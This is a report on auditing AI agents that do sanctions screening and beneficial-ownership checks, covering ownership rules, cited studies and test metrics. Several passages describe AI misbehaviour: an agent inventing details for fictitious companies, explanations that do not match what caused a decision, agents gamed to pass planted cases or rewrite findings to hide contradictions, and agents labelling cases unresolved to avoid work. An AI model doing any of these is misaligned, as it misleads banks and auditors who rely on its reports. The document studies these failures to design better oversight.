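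UK sanctions regulations, such as the Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019, extend an asset freeze to any company that a listed person owns or controls, directly or indirectly. Ownership means holding more than 50% of the shares or voting rights, or the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board. A person controls a company if it is reasonable to expect that they could get it to act as they wish, by whatever means, in most cases or in significant respects. OFSI doesn't normally add together the stakes of separate listed persons, unless they have a joint arrangement or one of them controls the other's rights.

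### One chain under three tests

Suppose that:

- X, a blocked person, owns 50% of company A;
- A owns 40% of company B;
- Y, another blocked person, owns 10% of B.

Nobody else in the chain is blocked, and B wants to open an account.

Multiplying along the chain gives X 20% of B (50% × 40%). Y has 10%, so together they have 30%, which looks safely below OFAC's threshold.

OFAC works down the ownership chain from the top, treating each company as either blocked or not blocked, rather than multiplying the percentages. X is blocked and owns 50% of A, so A is blocked. All of A's 40% stake in B then counts as blocked ownership, not just X's half of it. Y is also blocked, and adding Y's 10% brings the total to 50%, so B is blocked too.

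OFAC's guidance supports both steps. Subject to Inquiry reports an example in which X owns 50% of A and A owns 50% of B. OFAC considers X to own 50% of B indirectly, rather than the 25% that multiplying the stakes would give, so B is blocked. Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* quotes the guidance on adding stakes together, which gives the example of X and Y each owning 25% of the same company. The chain above combines the two examples.

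Under this method, a small change in one shareholding can cause a large change in the result. If X held 49% of A instead of 50%, A would not be blocked, none of its stake in B would count, and blocked ownership of B would fall from 50% to 10%. An agent that misreads one digit on a shareholder list can therefore reverse the result for a company two layers further down.

The EU and UK tests can give a different result when a stake rises from 50% to 51%, because control through shares in the EU and ownership in the UK both require more than half. The table shows how this increase in X's stake in A affects the results.

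| Test | X owns 50% of A | X owns 51% of A |
|---|---|---|
| OFAC's 50 percent rule | A and B are both blocked | A and B are both blocked |
| EU beneficial ownership of B | X has 20% and Y has 10%, so neither counts through shares alone | X counts, because X controls A and A has a direct stake of at least 25% in B |
| UK ownership | X doesn't own A or B | X owns A but not B |
| UK control | A person has to judge whether X or Y controls A or B | A person has to judge whether X or Y controls B |

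The EU result could change even if the shareholdings stayed the same. William Fry notes that the European Commission can lower the threshold to 15% or less for companies with a high risk of money laundering, and X's 20% of B would then be enough to meet it.

It would be dangerous to use the EU's 25% threshold to decide which owners to screen for sanctions. With X at 50% of A, the agent would drop both X and Y as too small, and the bank would screen neither. If the bank is subject to US law, it could then open an account for a blocked company without seeing an alert. The agent should instead collect every owner it can find, including those with small stakes, and the bank should screen them all before applying any threshold. The software also needs to store a separate result for each legal test. Multiplication puts X's stake in B at 20%, but OFAC's method counts all of A's 40%, and a single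 "ownership percentage" field can't hold both.

### Finding a parent with a different name

The agent has to find the companies in the ownership chain before anyone can calculate percentages, and the companies' names may not show that they are related. For example, HEICO Corp owns Blue Aerospace LLC, but comparing the two names would not reveal this.

Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, measured how often software misses such links, using US federal contract records in which suppliers report their ultimate parent to a government registry. Removing companies that named themselves as their own parent, and some obviously wrong entries, left 13,716 links. In 55%, the parent and subsidiary had the same name apart from punctuation and capitals. In 21.5%, the names differed but shared a distinctive word, and in 23.5% they shared none.

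Five methods were tested on identifying which pairs of names belonged together. All five found nearly every pair with identical names. The best found 64% of the pairs that shared a distinctive word, but only 4.7% of those that shared none.

Software would rarely compare the names in that last group. There are too many possible pairs to check them all, so a matching system first draws up a shortlist. Gupta tried seven ways of doing this, including comparisons of sound, address and meaning. Even combined, they shortlisted only 6.8% of the links without a shared word. Addresses helped little because 94% of the parent companies never appeared as suppliers themselves, and the records had no address for them.

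Gupta concludes that the system has to look for ownership evidence outside the records, such as in company filings. This is a good argument for using an agent, which can open an annual report and read the list of subsidiaries. But Gupta didn't test an agent, or check whether a language model already knows who owns these companies.

Gupta's results on data quality show the risk of relying on a single register. The government publishes the same registrations through two channels. Gupta compared them for 248 companies that had a parent in both, and found substantially different parents in 18.5% of cases. Some companies had changed hands between the two snapshots, some registrations had not been updated after a takeover, and some were wrong. One record listed an Australian subsidiary as the ultimate parent of Raytheon Company, the American defence contractor.

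Gupta tried to remove such errors with an automatic rule that flagged families whose names didn't fit together. The rule caught a moving company that was supposedly the parent of 103 waste-management businesses, but it also flagged Arctic Slope Regional Corporation, whose subsidiaries are genuine. He couldn't find a setting that separated the false families from the genuine ones, so he read 28 large families himself and excluded eight.

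Most of the links without a shared word were correct. Of 794 he could check, 64% appeared in subsidiary lists filed with the US securities regulator. The share of correct links is probably higher, because those lists leave out minor subsidiaries.

The benchmark covers one country and one year, and it links each company to its ultimate parent without showing the layers between. It tests an important part of an ownership check, but it leaves out the ownership percentages and the natural persons at the top, which determine whether the customer is blocked.

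### An agent that searches a company register

In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, Capozzi and Helbing (2026) describe an agent they built that comes closer to doing beneficial-ownership checks. It answers questions about seven years of notices in the Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce, which publishes events such as company formations, board changes and bankruptcies in German, French and Italian.

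Software first turned the gazette's structured fields into a graph of companies, people and events. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then read the text of selected notices to find people and companies that those fields left out. When a user asks a question, the agent searches the graph with a restricted set of tools. It can retry up to three times if a search fails, and the user can inspect every search and the records it returned.

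On 60 questions that the researchers wrote and checked by hand, the agent's answers scored an average of 0.83 out of 1 for correctness. The best system that searched the notices as plain text scored 0.26. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its scores correlated reasonably well with human scores on a sample of 40. The agent found relevant evidence for 95% of the questions, but it both found relevant evidence and gave a substantially correct answer for only 80%.

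The researchers' manual review of 120 notices is more worrying for ownership checks. The model had found 96% of the people but only 65% of the additional companies, and had correctly recorded only 48% of the links between a person or company and their role, such as owner or liquidator. If a link is missing, the finished graph may omit an owner, and the agent searching it is unlikely to notice.

Mistakes also carried over from one question to the next. In one conversation, the agent treated a company before and after it went into liquidation as two different companies, then counted too many connected companies in its next answer. In an ownership chain, an error like that could add a layer that doesn't exist or split one owner's stake between two names.

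The reverse can happen with people, because Swiss notices give individuals no stable official identifier. The graph groups them by name, so it could merge two owners called Hans Müller into one. Capozzi and Helbing describe the graph as a conservative representation rather than a complete reconstruction, and say it is not meant to replace expert judgment. They tested only one country's register and reported no results on ownership percentages or on identifying beneficial owners. A newer model would probably read the notices better, but it couldn't identify an owner whose name the gazette never published.

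### Reading the documents

When registers don't identify the beneficial owner, the bank asks the customer for documents, many of which arrive as scans. Han, Zhang and colleagues tested a system for extracting information from such documents in *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026). The system converts each page to text, ranks the pages by how likely they are to contain the required fields, and sends only the highest-ranked pages to a model that processes text and layout together. A person can then review the extracted fields.

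The best version got 87.27% of the fields right on 120 documents from real customer checks. That is useful for an analyst who would otherwise search dozens of pages, but risky as the basis for an ownership chain. If a result depends on four fields and errors are independent, all four will be right only about 58% of the time. Real errors may cluster in the worst scans, in which case more documents would be entirely correct and the rest would be less reliable.

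Newer agents can do more with difficult documents. In *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), a test of document reading, an OpenAI agent copied ownership relationships from handwritten diagrams of a fund, took the funding amounts from tables, and wrote a program with exact decimal arithmetic to calculate how the contributions flowed through the structure. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on diagrams of relationships, and GPT-6 Astra did best on long single pages.

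The same study found that systems tended to cite labels that appear word for word in a document and to leave out calculated fields. A reviewer might therefore get a link to the page showing A's 40% stake in B, but no explanation of how the agent used that stake to determine B's status. If a fixed rule does the calculation, the software can list every input and every step.

These studies test linking company names, answering questions about a register, and extracting data from documents. None tests a full ownership determination, which would mean starting with a customer, tracing each layer to natural persons, calculating the percentages, judging control, and comparing the result with a known answer. Multiplying their accuracy figures together would give a number with little meaning, because the studies used different data and scored different things. A bank has to test the whole process on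 ownership structures that its own experts have already worked out.

### Who should do what

The evidence supports giving agents much of the searching but not the final decision on a complicated ownership structure. A person would struggle to read millions of notices. The table shows a proposed division of the work.

| Task | Who does it | When to hand the case to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Collect register extracts, filings and shareholder lists | Agent | A required document is missing, or two sources conflict |
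| Link a shareholder to the next company in the chain | Agent proposes, and a rule compares registration numbers | The link depends on the name alone |
| Calculate percentages under each legal test | Rule | A missing stake could change the result |
| Screen every person and company found | Screening software | The software raises an alert that the agent may not clear |
| Judge control, nominees and trusts | Person, with evidence the agent has collected | Always |
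| Choose between conflicting registers | Person | Always |

The rule for OFAC's test marks every listed person as blocked, then adds up the stakes that blocked owners hold in each company. Any company where those stakes reach 50% is also blocked, and the calculation repeats until nothing changes. This works even when companies own shares in each other, which would make an agent that only follows the chain upwards loop endlessly.

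The rule needs the full shareholder list at each layer. If the stakes add up to 90%, a shareholder is missing. If they add up to 110%, the agent has probably combined documents from different dates or counted a shareholder twice. A model's summary might hide such a discrepancy, but the software can block the calculation until somebody explains it.

Control is harder to reduce to a rule. The agent can collect shareholder agreements and records of voting rights, board appointments and who signs for the company. It can also flag a director who sits on the boards of 200 companies at the same address, which is common among professional nominees. An investigator then has to decide whether that director acts for someone else. Many nominees are legal, so the pattern justifies questions rather than a refusal.

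Trusts are similarly difficult because there may be no shares to multiply. A trustee holds the assets, the beneficiaries receive the income, and the person who set up the trust may have kept the power to replace the trustee. The agent can find the clauses in the trust deed that grant these powers, but deciding their combined effect is a legal judgment.

A person should also review any stake that recently fell below a threshold. If X sold 2% of A to his brother a week before the sanctions took effect, X's holding may have dropped from 51% to 49%. Applying the rule would correctly place 49% below OFAC's threshold, but it wouldn't establish whether the brother paid for the shares or will vote as X tells him to.

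Despite these limits, not every company needs to go to an investigator. Suppose a local bakery has two owners, both natural persons. The register and the company's own papers agree, the shares add up to 100%, the passports match, and nothing suggests that anyone else has control. An agent could complete that file by itself, with the bank checking a sample of such files, although in the EU a person would still have to decide whether to accept a new customer. If the agent finds a trust, a nominee, a conflict between sources or a layer it can't trace, it should lose the authority to complete the file and only propose an answer.

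### Letting the answer be "unresolved"

An agent that must always name an owner may name the wrong one. *Attribute or Abstain* (2026) tested systems that look up African businesses online. The test included 24 invented companies. The simpler systems never reported details for these, but the agent reported details of other, real companies for five of them. For the fictitious Benue Crestline Agro Industries Ltd, it returned 17 real firms.

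The agent's checks, meant to prevent unsupported claims, assessed whether each firm it found was genuine, but nothing tied the firm to the company in the question. An ownership agent could make the same mistake with Nadir's holding company. It could find a real business with a similar name and carefully document its owners, producing a file about the wrong company in which every link works.

So the agent, the software and the human reviewer must all be able to answer "unresolved". This differs from a finding that nobody reaches 25%, which requires a complete list of shareholders, and from "no record found", which may mean only that the agent misspelled the name or searched in the wrong country.

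A rule can test whether a gap in ownership information matters by calculating the result twice, first assuming that none of the unknown owners are blocked, then that all of them are. Suppose X, who is blocked, owns 45% of A, and a company whose shareholders are secret owns another 10%. A owns 40% of B, and Y, who is also blocked, owns 10% of B. If the hidden shareholders are not blocked, blocked ownership of A is 45%, so A isn't blocked and only Y's 10% of B counts. If they are blocked, blocked ownership of A is 55%, so A's 40% of B counts as well and the total reaches 50%. Because B is blocked in one case and not in the other, its status is unresolved.

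If the secretive company owned 3% of A instead, blocked ownership of A could not exceed 48%. A would not be blocked under OFAC's rule whoever the hidden owners were, so an investigator would not need to spend a week identifying them to apply the rule. It would still be unclear who controls A, because a small shareholder can have special voting rights.

A new account should stay closed while its case is unresolved, and neither the agent nor a timer should be able to approve it. The handoff file should name the ownership layer the agent couldn't trace past, list the registers it searched and the company numbers it used, and give the range of possible results. It should also name the document most likely to settle the case, which for A might be a certified shareholder list from the secretive company.

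The investigator may not find the answer either. If the form can't be closed without an owner's name, a tired investigator will be tempted to enter the most plausible one. The bank can instead ask the customer for more evidence, limit the relationship to what the known facts allow, or turn the customer down. *Article 25 Additional information on the customer and the beneficial owners*, a draft standard AMLA published in February 2026, would require firms applying enhanced checks to obtain additional information, partly to satisfy themselves that a company's ownership and control structure is "authentic and accurate".

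An agent could avoid hard work by calling everything unresolved, leaving the bank to pay investigators for searches the agent should have done. Requiring a record of each search limits this, and so does the double calculation, because gaps that can't affect the result no longer count as a reason to hand over. Some ownership structures will still take a person days to trace, and an agent that guesses at the owner only hides the need for that work.

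A resolved ownership structure can also go out of date. In February 2026, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network stopped requiring banks to identify and verify a company's owners again each time it opens another account, as *Provable Compliance* (2026) explains. Banks still have to verify the owners at the start and update the information when the risk changes. An agent can watch registers for new shareholders, directors or mergers and reopen the file when it finds one. It can safely do this without human approval, since reopening a file by mistake leads to one unnecessary review.

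## Performance measures an auditor can test

Agreement with a bank's investigators, which vendors often report as evidence that an agent works, can favor an agent that misses every true match over one that catches them all. Suppose investigators correctly judge 100,000 alerts, of which 50 are true matches. An agent that clears every alert agrees with them 99.95% of the time but misses all 50 listed people. An agent that catches all 50 but needlessly escalates 1,000 innocent customers agrees only 99% of the time.

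SymphonyAI's figure of over 98% agreement is therefore compatible with any miss rate. Investigators also make mistakes, and an agent that repeats those mistakes scores higher on agreement. Workload saved and alerts handled per hour are no better as evidence of safety, since the agent that clears everything would save all the level 1 work and handle alerts very quickly.

An auditor can seldom judge an agent by counting the true matches it has caught, because most firms have none. According to the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 95% of the screening firms that report to the regulator had found no true match among their clients since 2022. Those firms may have no customers on a sanctions list or may have missed them.

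An auditor needs measures that distinguish these possibilities. The set below is a proposal, not a regulatory standard.

| Measure | Formula | Source of the data | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Planted listed people not escalated ÷ all planted listed people, for each script and name type | Invented customers based on real list entries | Listed people whom the search or the agent misses |
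| False escalation rate | Planted innocent customers escalated ÷ all planted innocent customers | Invented namesakes of listed people | An agent that avoids misses by escalating almost everything |
| Error rate among clearances | Wrong clearances ÷ clearances sampled | Random sample of live clearances, which a person decides afresh | Common faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Contradiction rate | Decisions that conflict with the agent's own findings ÷ all decisions | Findings and decisions in the log | Clearances that the agent's own analysis doesn't support |
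| Overridden clearances | Proposed clearances that reviewers escalate ÷ proposed clearances reviewed | Reviewers' decisions | Agent errors, or reviewers who have stopped checking |
| Overridden escalations | Escalated alerts that reviewers clear ÷ escalated alerts reviewed | Reviewers' decisions | Needless work |
| Time to hold and to report | Time of the hold or report − time of the alert | System timestamps | Money that moves while a case waits |
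| Inconsistency rate | Alerts with different decisions over five runs ÷ alerts rerun | Stored case files | Decisions that depend on chance |
| New misses after a change | Planted people caught before the change but missed after it | The same planted cases, run twice | Updates that make the system worse |

### Planting listed people

The bank can turn real list entries into invented customers, as Huyut did, and add them to its customer records. This tests the data feed and the search as well as the agent, and a planted customer who raises no alert counts as a miss. The FCA describes a wholesale bank where a failed data feed left a set of transactions unscreened for a long time, and routine monitoring didn't catch the fault. Daily planted payments through the same feed would probably have revealed it, because they would have stopped raising alerts.

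The planted names should include the kinds that real systems mishandle. When the FCA tested firms' screening software, some systems excluded one-word names or names containing digits by default. Others failed without an alert when a name was too long for the field, and honorifics could push a match below the threshold. Several firms had to ask their vendors why these names had failed.

The bank should report the results separately for each script and name type. Suppose it plants 270 people under Latin names and catches them all, then plants 30 with Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling and misses nine. Its overall miss rate is 3%, but the rate for the second group is 30%.

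The FCA's published results, 90% for exact names and 75% for variants, are shares of the alerts raised in its tests. Read literally, they leave out any listed name that raised no alert, so an auditor can't convert them into miss rates.

Technical failures need a separate count. In Huyut's pilot, the model GLM-5.3 returned a readable decision on only 59.3% of 150 alerts because its hidden reasoning used up the space allowed for its output, and he dropped the model. In the main experiment, he counted unreadable replies as escalations. This is the safe choice, but a model that often fails this way could have a very low miss rate only because it seldom returns a readable decision.

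The bank should also run a simple rule on the planted cases, since this can expose errors in the test data, as it did in Huyut's experiment.

### How many cases are enough

If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses among *n* planted people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1% and 300 planted people, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who sees no misses in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

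If a sample of *n* cases contains no misses, the upper bound is about 3/*n*, so 1,000 cases give a bound of 0.3%. In a sample of 300, one miss raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

The calculation applies separately to each group. If the bank divides 300 planted people equally among six name types, each type has 50, and catching all 50 only puts an upper bound of 6% on the miss rate for that type. Lowering that bound to 1% for all six types takes 1,800 planted people. Planted people are easy to generate, so a bank has little reason to stop at 300.

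Random samples of cleared alerts are weak evidence about rare errors. If one clearance in 10,000 is wrong, a sample of 1,000 has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one wrong clearance, and the reviewer still has to notice the error.

Even a low rate of wrong clearances could be serious. Suppose 100,000 alerts include 50 true matches. If one clearance in 10,000 is wrong, the bank misses about ten listed people, or 20% of the true matches. It would have to review about 30,000 clearances for a 95% chance of including at least one of those errors.

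An auditor can improve the odds of finding wrong clearances by sampling where it expects errors. Suppose there are ten wrong clearances, all among the 5,000 alerts that the agent cleared on the name alone. A random sample of 1,000 of those alerts would have about an 89% chance of including at least one. But if the errors are elsewhere, the targeted sample will contain none of them, so the auditor should still draw part of the sample from all clearances.

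### Why planted tests and random samples need each other

Planted tests can measure rare failures because the bank chooses how many listed people to plant, but they cover only the failures somebody thought of. A random sample comes from the real queue, so it can include failures nobody expected.

The FCA found placeholder dates of birth in some firms' customer records. Suppose a bank's old system entered 1 January 1900 whenever the real date was missing, and its agent treats that as a date conflict and clears the alert. The test customers planted among the alerts all have realistic dates, so the agent passes the planted test. If placeholders account for 2% of clearances, a random sample of 1,000 clearances will contain about 20 of them. Most of those customers will be innocent, but an attentive reviewer will see that the agent cleared them for a bad reason. The bank can then plant listed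 people with placeholder dates and measure how many the agent misses.

The reviewer should judge the evidence for each clearance as well as the result, because a clearance of an innocent customer can be correct by luck. Faulty reasons are also much more common than failures to catch a listed person.

The law firm TLT concludes from an FCA (2026) research note on synthetic data and money laundering that synthetic data is useful for experiments, but firms still have to validate their systems in real operation.

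### Contradictions and overrides

Software can calculate the contradiction rate across all live alerts because the calculation doesn't require knowing the correct decisions. Most of the misses by one of Huyut's models were decisions that contradicted the model's own findings. At a contradiction rate of 1.4%, a bank would find 1,400 contradictory decisions in 100,000 alerts and could send them all to a person.

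Overrides need two separate rates, one for escalations that reviewers clear and one for proposed clearances that reviewers escalate. Reviewers will clear nearly all escalated alerts because nearly all are false, so an override rate of 98% for escalations may be normal. Two proposed clearances that reviewers escalate in a month could matter more than 900 escalations they clear, but a combined rate would hide those two.

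A low rate of overridden clearances is hard to interpret unless the bank knows how many wrong clearances the reviewers had a chance to catch. It can find out by planting wrong recommendations. If it plants 40 and the reviewers overturn 12, they catch 30% of that kind of error. The bank can use that 30% in the escalation formula instead of assuming 90%.

### Delays

About 44% of firms told the FCA that they resolved name-screening alerts within one working day on average, and over a quarter took three to five days. Some couldn't produce figures. Firms took much longer to report potential breaches. In 2025, they reported them an average of 116 days after identifying them, compared with 120 days in 2024.

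An average can hide a long delay. If a bank places a hold within one minute on 99 alerts and after four days on the hundredth, the average is just under an hour. The auditor should ask for the median and the slowest cases, and find out how much money moved during each delay.

When measuring how long a freeze takes, the clock should stop only once payments from the account are blocked. At one retail bank in the FCA's review, staff put markers on a sanctioned customer's accounts without cancelling the linked products, and a card payment and an internal transfer still went through. A bank can test for this by attempting a payment from a test customer's account after the hold is placed.

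### Repeatability

An agent can reach different decisions on the same file because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *LLM4Trust* (2026) defines an inconsistency rate as the share of cases where repeated runs (five in the paper) don't all produce the same output. For sanctions alerts, the bank should compare the decisions and main findings, since a change of wording alone is harmless.

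Banks can reduce the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to 0, so that it always chooses the most probable next piece of text, but its output may still vary. In tests on financial tasks, *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that two small models were perfectly consistent at temperature 0, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time across all tasks and temperatures.

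Five runs can also miss an unstable decision. If an agent clears a particular listed person in 20% of runs, there is about a 33% chance that all five runs will give the same decision. The bank should use more runs for the planted cases that matter most. It shouldn't treat consistency as accuracy, because an agent that clears everything has an inconsistency rate of zero.

### Before and after a change

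The FCA's examples of good practice include testing after material changes to lists or systems. The bank should run the same planted cases before and after the change and compare them person by person. If the old model missed six people out of 300 and the new one misses six different people, the miss rate hasn't changed, but the new model has introduced six failures.

The bank also needs new test cases when the watchlist changes, because planted customers based on last month's entries can't show whether the system loaded this month's additions. The bank can draw a few names from each official update and check that they raise alerts. It should take these names from the government's list, not the vendor's copy, because the FCA's tests found errors and omissions in lists from outside vendors.

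The Wolfsberg Group recommends independent testing by qualified staff from internal audit, a separate compliance group or an outside firm. Independence matters especially for comparisons like these, because the team that wants to launch a new model has a reason to choose easy cases.

### What the log must hold

Suppose an investigator asks in 2030 why the bank cleared Abdurrahman Nadir's alert in 2026. By then the list entry may have changed, Nadir may have a new passport, and the provider may have withdrawn the model. A bank subject to US law has to keep its sanctions records for 10 years, so the log must make the decision understandable without a rerun. It should hold:

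- **The alert:** its time, the matching score, the threshold, and the versions of the screening software and the watchlist.
- **The evidence:** copies of the customer record, documents and list entry as they were that day. Links aren't enough, because the pages behind them can change.
- **The searches:** every query the agent made and what came back, including empty results.
- **The system:** the model's exact version, settings and prompt, the policy in force, and any stored rules the agent used.
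- **The output:** the agent's unedited reply, its findings and decision, and any attempts that failed a check.
- **The permission:** which authority limits the software checked, and the result of each check.
- **The people:** who reviewed the case, what they saw, their first judgment, their final decision and their reasons.
- **The actions:** when the bank held or released the money, and when it filed any report.

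Much of the entry on the system follows *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025). The guidelines also recommend keeping the random seed, which fixes the model's random choices as far as possible, and the system fingerprint, which identifies the provider's configuration. Even with both, a rerun may produce a different answer.

The searches are especially important in an ownership check because an auditor needs to see which registers the agent opened, which company number it followed at each layer, and where it stopped. Capozzi and Helbing's Swiss registry agent already shows its users this kind of record, and a bank could save the same information in the case file.

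The bank also has to prevent anyone from changing the log afterwards. It can compute a cryptographic hash of each record, a short code that changes if someone edits the record, and store it in a system that the agent and its owners can't alter.

### The recorded reason and the actual cause

A complete log reliably records the model's inputs and outputs. The agent's explanation is one of those outputs, and it may not describe what caused the decision. Suppose the agent clears Nadir partly because it read a flattering newspaper profile of him. It could still write that it cleared him because the dates of birth differ.

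*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that demonstrate this problem. In one, researchers added a suggested answer to a question. Models usually adopted the answer and wrote a justification for it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It partly used a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits.

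These models are now old, and Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that tests with suggested answers can overstate the problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a newer study of 12 open-weight models, whose stated reasoning was faithful between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did, so a bank can't assume that a larger model states its reasoning more faithfully.

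An auditor can test a recorded reason by changing the fact it relies on. If the agent recorded that it cleared Nadir because the dates differed, the auditor can rerun the case with identical dates. If the agent still clears him, the difference in dates wasn't necessary for the decision. The auditor can also remove the newspaper profile and keep the original dates. If the agent now escalates, the profile affected the decision even though the explanation didn't mention it. Each version needs several runs, because a single changed answer may be due to chance.

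### A triage system that tests its own reasons

In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built similar checks into a system for reviewing money-laundering alerts. The system follows four steps to decide whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate each alert.

1. The software collects an evidence bundle, which can include the bank's policy, the customer's profile, the rule that raised the alert, the transactions and similar past cases. Each item has an identifier.
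2. A language model makes a decision and explains it. It may cite only items in the bundle, and must separate supporting evidence from contradicting or missing evidence.
3. A verifier checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates agree with them. If a check fails, the model receives a description of the error and tries again.
4. The system makes a small, plausible change to a fact that the model claims was important, or removes a piece of evidence it cited. It then checks whether the decision and explanation change accordingly.

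The main test used SynthAML10, a synthetic dataset of 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions modelled on confidential data from the bank Spar Nord. The researchers trained their systems on earlier alerts and tested them on later ones. They also used AMLSim, a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among invented transactions.

| Result | Fixed rules | Model alone | Model with evidence | Evidence and change tests |
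|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious alerts escalated | 78% | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 18% | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Citations to items that exist | – | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited items contain the stated facts | – | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Correct response when key evidence disappears | – | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Wrong amounts, dates or thresholds | – | 11% | 6% | 3% |
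| Invented policy | – | 14% | 5% | 2% |

Retrieving evidence produced most of the improvement in citations. The change tests mattered more for the link between evidence and decision, and the success rate on them rose from 57% to 76% in the complete system. However, about 2% of that system's citations referred to items that didn't exist, although the verifier should have rejected them.

Torres and colleagues report that their system had the best overall performance, with an F1 score of 62% against 29% for the fixed rules. But the system failed to escalate 25% of suspicious alerts, compared with 22% for the rules, so the gain came entirely from fewer false escalations. Some of the alerts the system didn't escalate may have gone to "monitor" instead of being dismissed.

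The measure of supported sentences is also easy to satisfy, because it checks whether the cited evidence contains the names and numbers in a sentence, not whether the evidence justifies the conclusion. The sentence "The dates of birth differ" would pass if it linked to Nadir's passport and the list entry. Torres and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are imperfect substitutes for expert review.

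Other limits make the results hard to apply to a bank. The data were synthetic, and the researchers had to convert labels such as "suspicious" into the three decisions. They used a set of rules or a simple scoring model to determine whether each change should have altered the decision, so the change tests partly measure agreement with those rules or that model. The paper doesn't name its language models, and its results table omits confidence intervals and any result for a planned test of whether irrelevant changes alter decisions.

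The design is still useful for an audit. Rerunning every alert would be slow and expensive, and Torres and colleagues suggest reserving the full process for ambiguous or high-risk cases. An auditor could apply the change tests to a few hundred past clearances at little cost and without delaying any customer.

### When a measure becomes a target

An agent can reach a miss rate of zero by escalating everything. The planted test cases therefore need to include innocent namesakes as well as listed people, and the bank should limit both the miss rate and the false escalation rate.

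Over-escalation can increase the number of listed people the bank misses. Suppose one agent misses 2% of listed people and escalates 1,000 alerts, and careful reviewers catch 90% of the true matches among them. The bank catches about 88% of listed people. Another agent misses nobody but escalates 20,000 alerts, and the overworked reviewers catch only 70% of the matches. The bank then catches only 70% of listed people, even though the second agent has the better score. The bank should therefore follow some planted cases through to the reviewer's final decision and the hold.

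Other measures can also be gamed. A developer can reduce contradictions by having the agent write its findings to fit its decision, for example by changing "variant spelling" to "different name". The agent still misses the match, but its findings no longer contradict its decision. A team that knows the planted cases can tune the agent to pass them, so the testers should keep some cases secret and replace them regularly. A manager can lower the override rate by making overrides tedious.

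Speed targets can lead analysts to skip required checks. In one FCA case, analysts at a wholesale bank were under pressure to meet internal targets and skipped mandatory sanctions escalation. They missed links to a sanctions-listed shipowner, and the bank processed salary payments connected with his vessels.

A bank can also keep its performance figures looking good by limiting what it tests. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, found that U.S. Bank had capped the number of alerts from its system for detecting suspicious transactions. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018), the bank tested transactions below its alert threshold and concluded that it was missing many potentially suspicious ones, but then stopped the tests because it lacked the staff to investigate more alerts. The US Department of Justice said in its complaint that the bank had only 32 anti-money-laundering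 investigators when its assets exceeded $340 billion, and that it hadn't had the system independently validated.

A count of open alerts would have made U.S. Bank's position look better than it was, because its cap on alerts kept cases out of the queue. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of every test the bank has started, including those it stopped, and find out who stopped them and what the last results were.

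## Who answers for an error

In March 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 over the bank's cap on alerts. He had received warnings about the monitoring system and the shortage of staff, and FinCEN found that he hadn't done enough about them. The bank had already paid far larger penalties.

When an AI agent clears someone on a sanctions list, the bank has to work out who is legally liable, who is accountable inside the firm, and who must fix the fault. These may be different parties. If the fault lies in an agent bought from a vendor, the bank is liable to the sanctions authority, one of its executives has to explain how the bank supervised the agent, and the vendor's engineers may be the only people who can fix the fault.

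### Liability to the sanctions authorities

Section 146 of Britain's Policing and Crime Act 2017 lets OFSI impose strict-liability penalties on a "person". A company counts as a person in law and an AI agent doesn't, so a clearance by the agent is the bank's own act. Under section 148, OFSI can also fine an officer of the company who consented to the breach or whose neglect led to it. A director who turned on automatic clearing after seeing bad test results could be fined. An ordinary analyst wouldn't normally count as an officer.

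US sanctions law has no exception for automated decisions, so a software fault doesn't excuse a breach. *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* (2019) lists faults in screening software among the root causes of the breaches OFAC has penalised.

The EU's asset-freeze rules on Russia are more lenient. Article 10 of Regulation 269/2014 protects a firm that didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking them. An agent makes this defence harder to use. Suppose it notes the variant spelling and the swapped date in Abdurrahman Nadir's file, then clears him anyway. Even if nobody at the bank reads the note, a court could decide that having it on file gave the bank reasonable cause to suspect a breach. Courts don't seem to have ruled on such a case yet.

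### Handing the work to a vendor

Article 18 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation lets a bank outsource compliance tasks if it notifies its supervisor before the work starts. The bank remains fully liable for whatever the provider does or fails to do. It must also be able to show the supervisor that it understands the reasoning behind the provider's work, which will be difficult if the provider treats its prompts and tests as trade secrets.

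Article 18 forbids outsourcing some tasks, including approving the bank's policies, deciding a customer's risk profile, and deciding to enter into a business relationship. A vendor that ran an agent for the bank and let it accept Nadir as a customer would therefore break Article 18. Article 76(5) separately requires human intervention. If the bank runs the agent itself under its own policy, the agent is probably a tool and not an outsourced service, because Article 18 covers tasks that service providers perform. Many products fall between the two, with the vendor hosting the agent and the bank choosing its settings.

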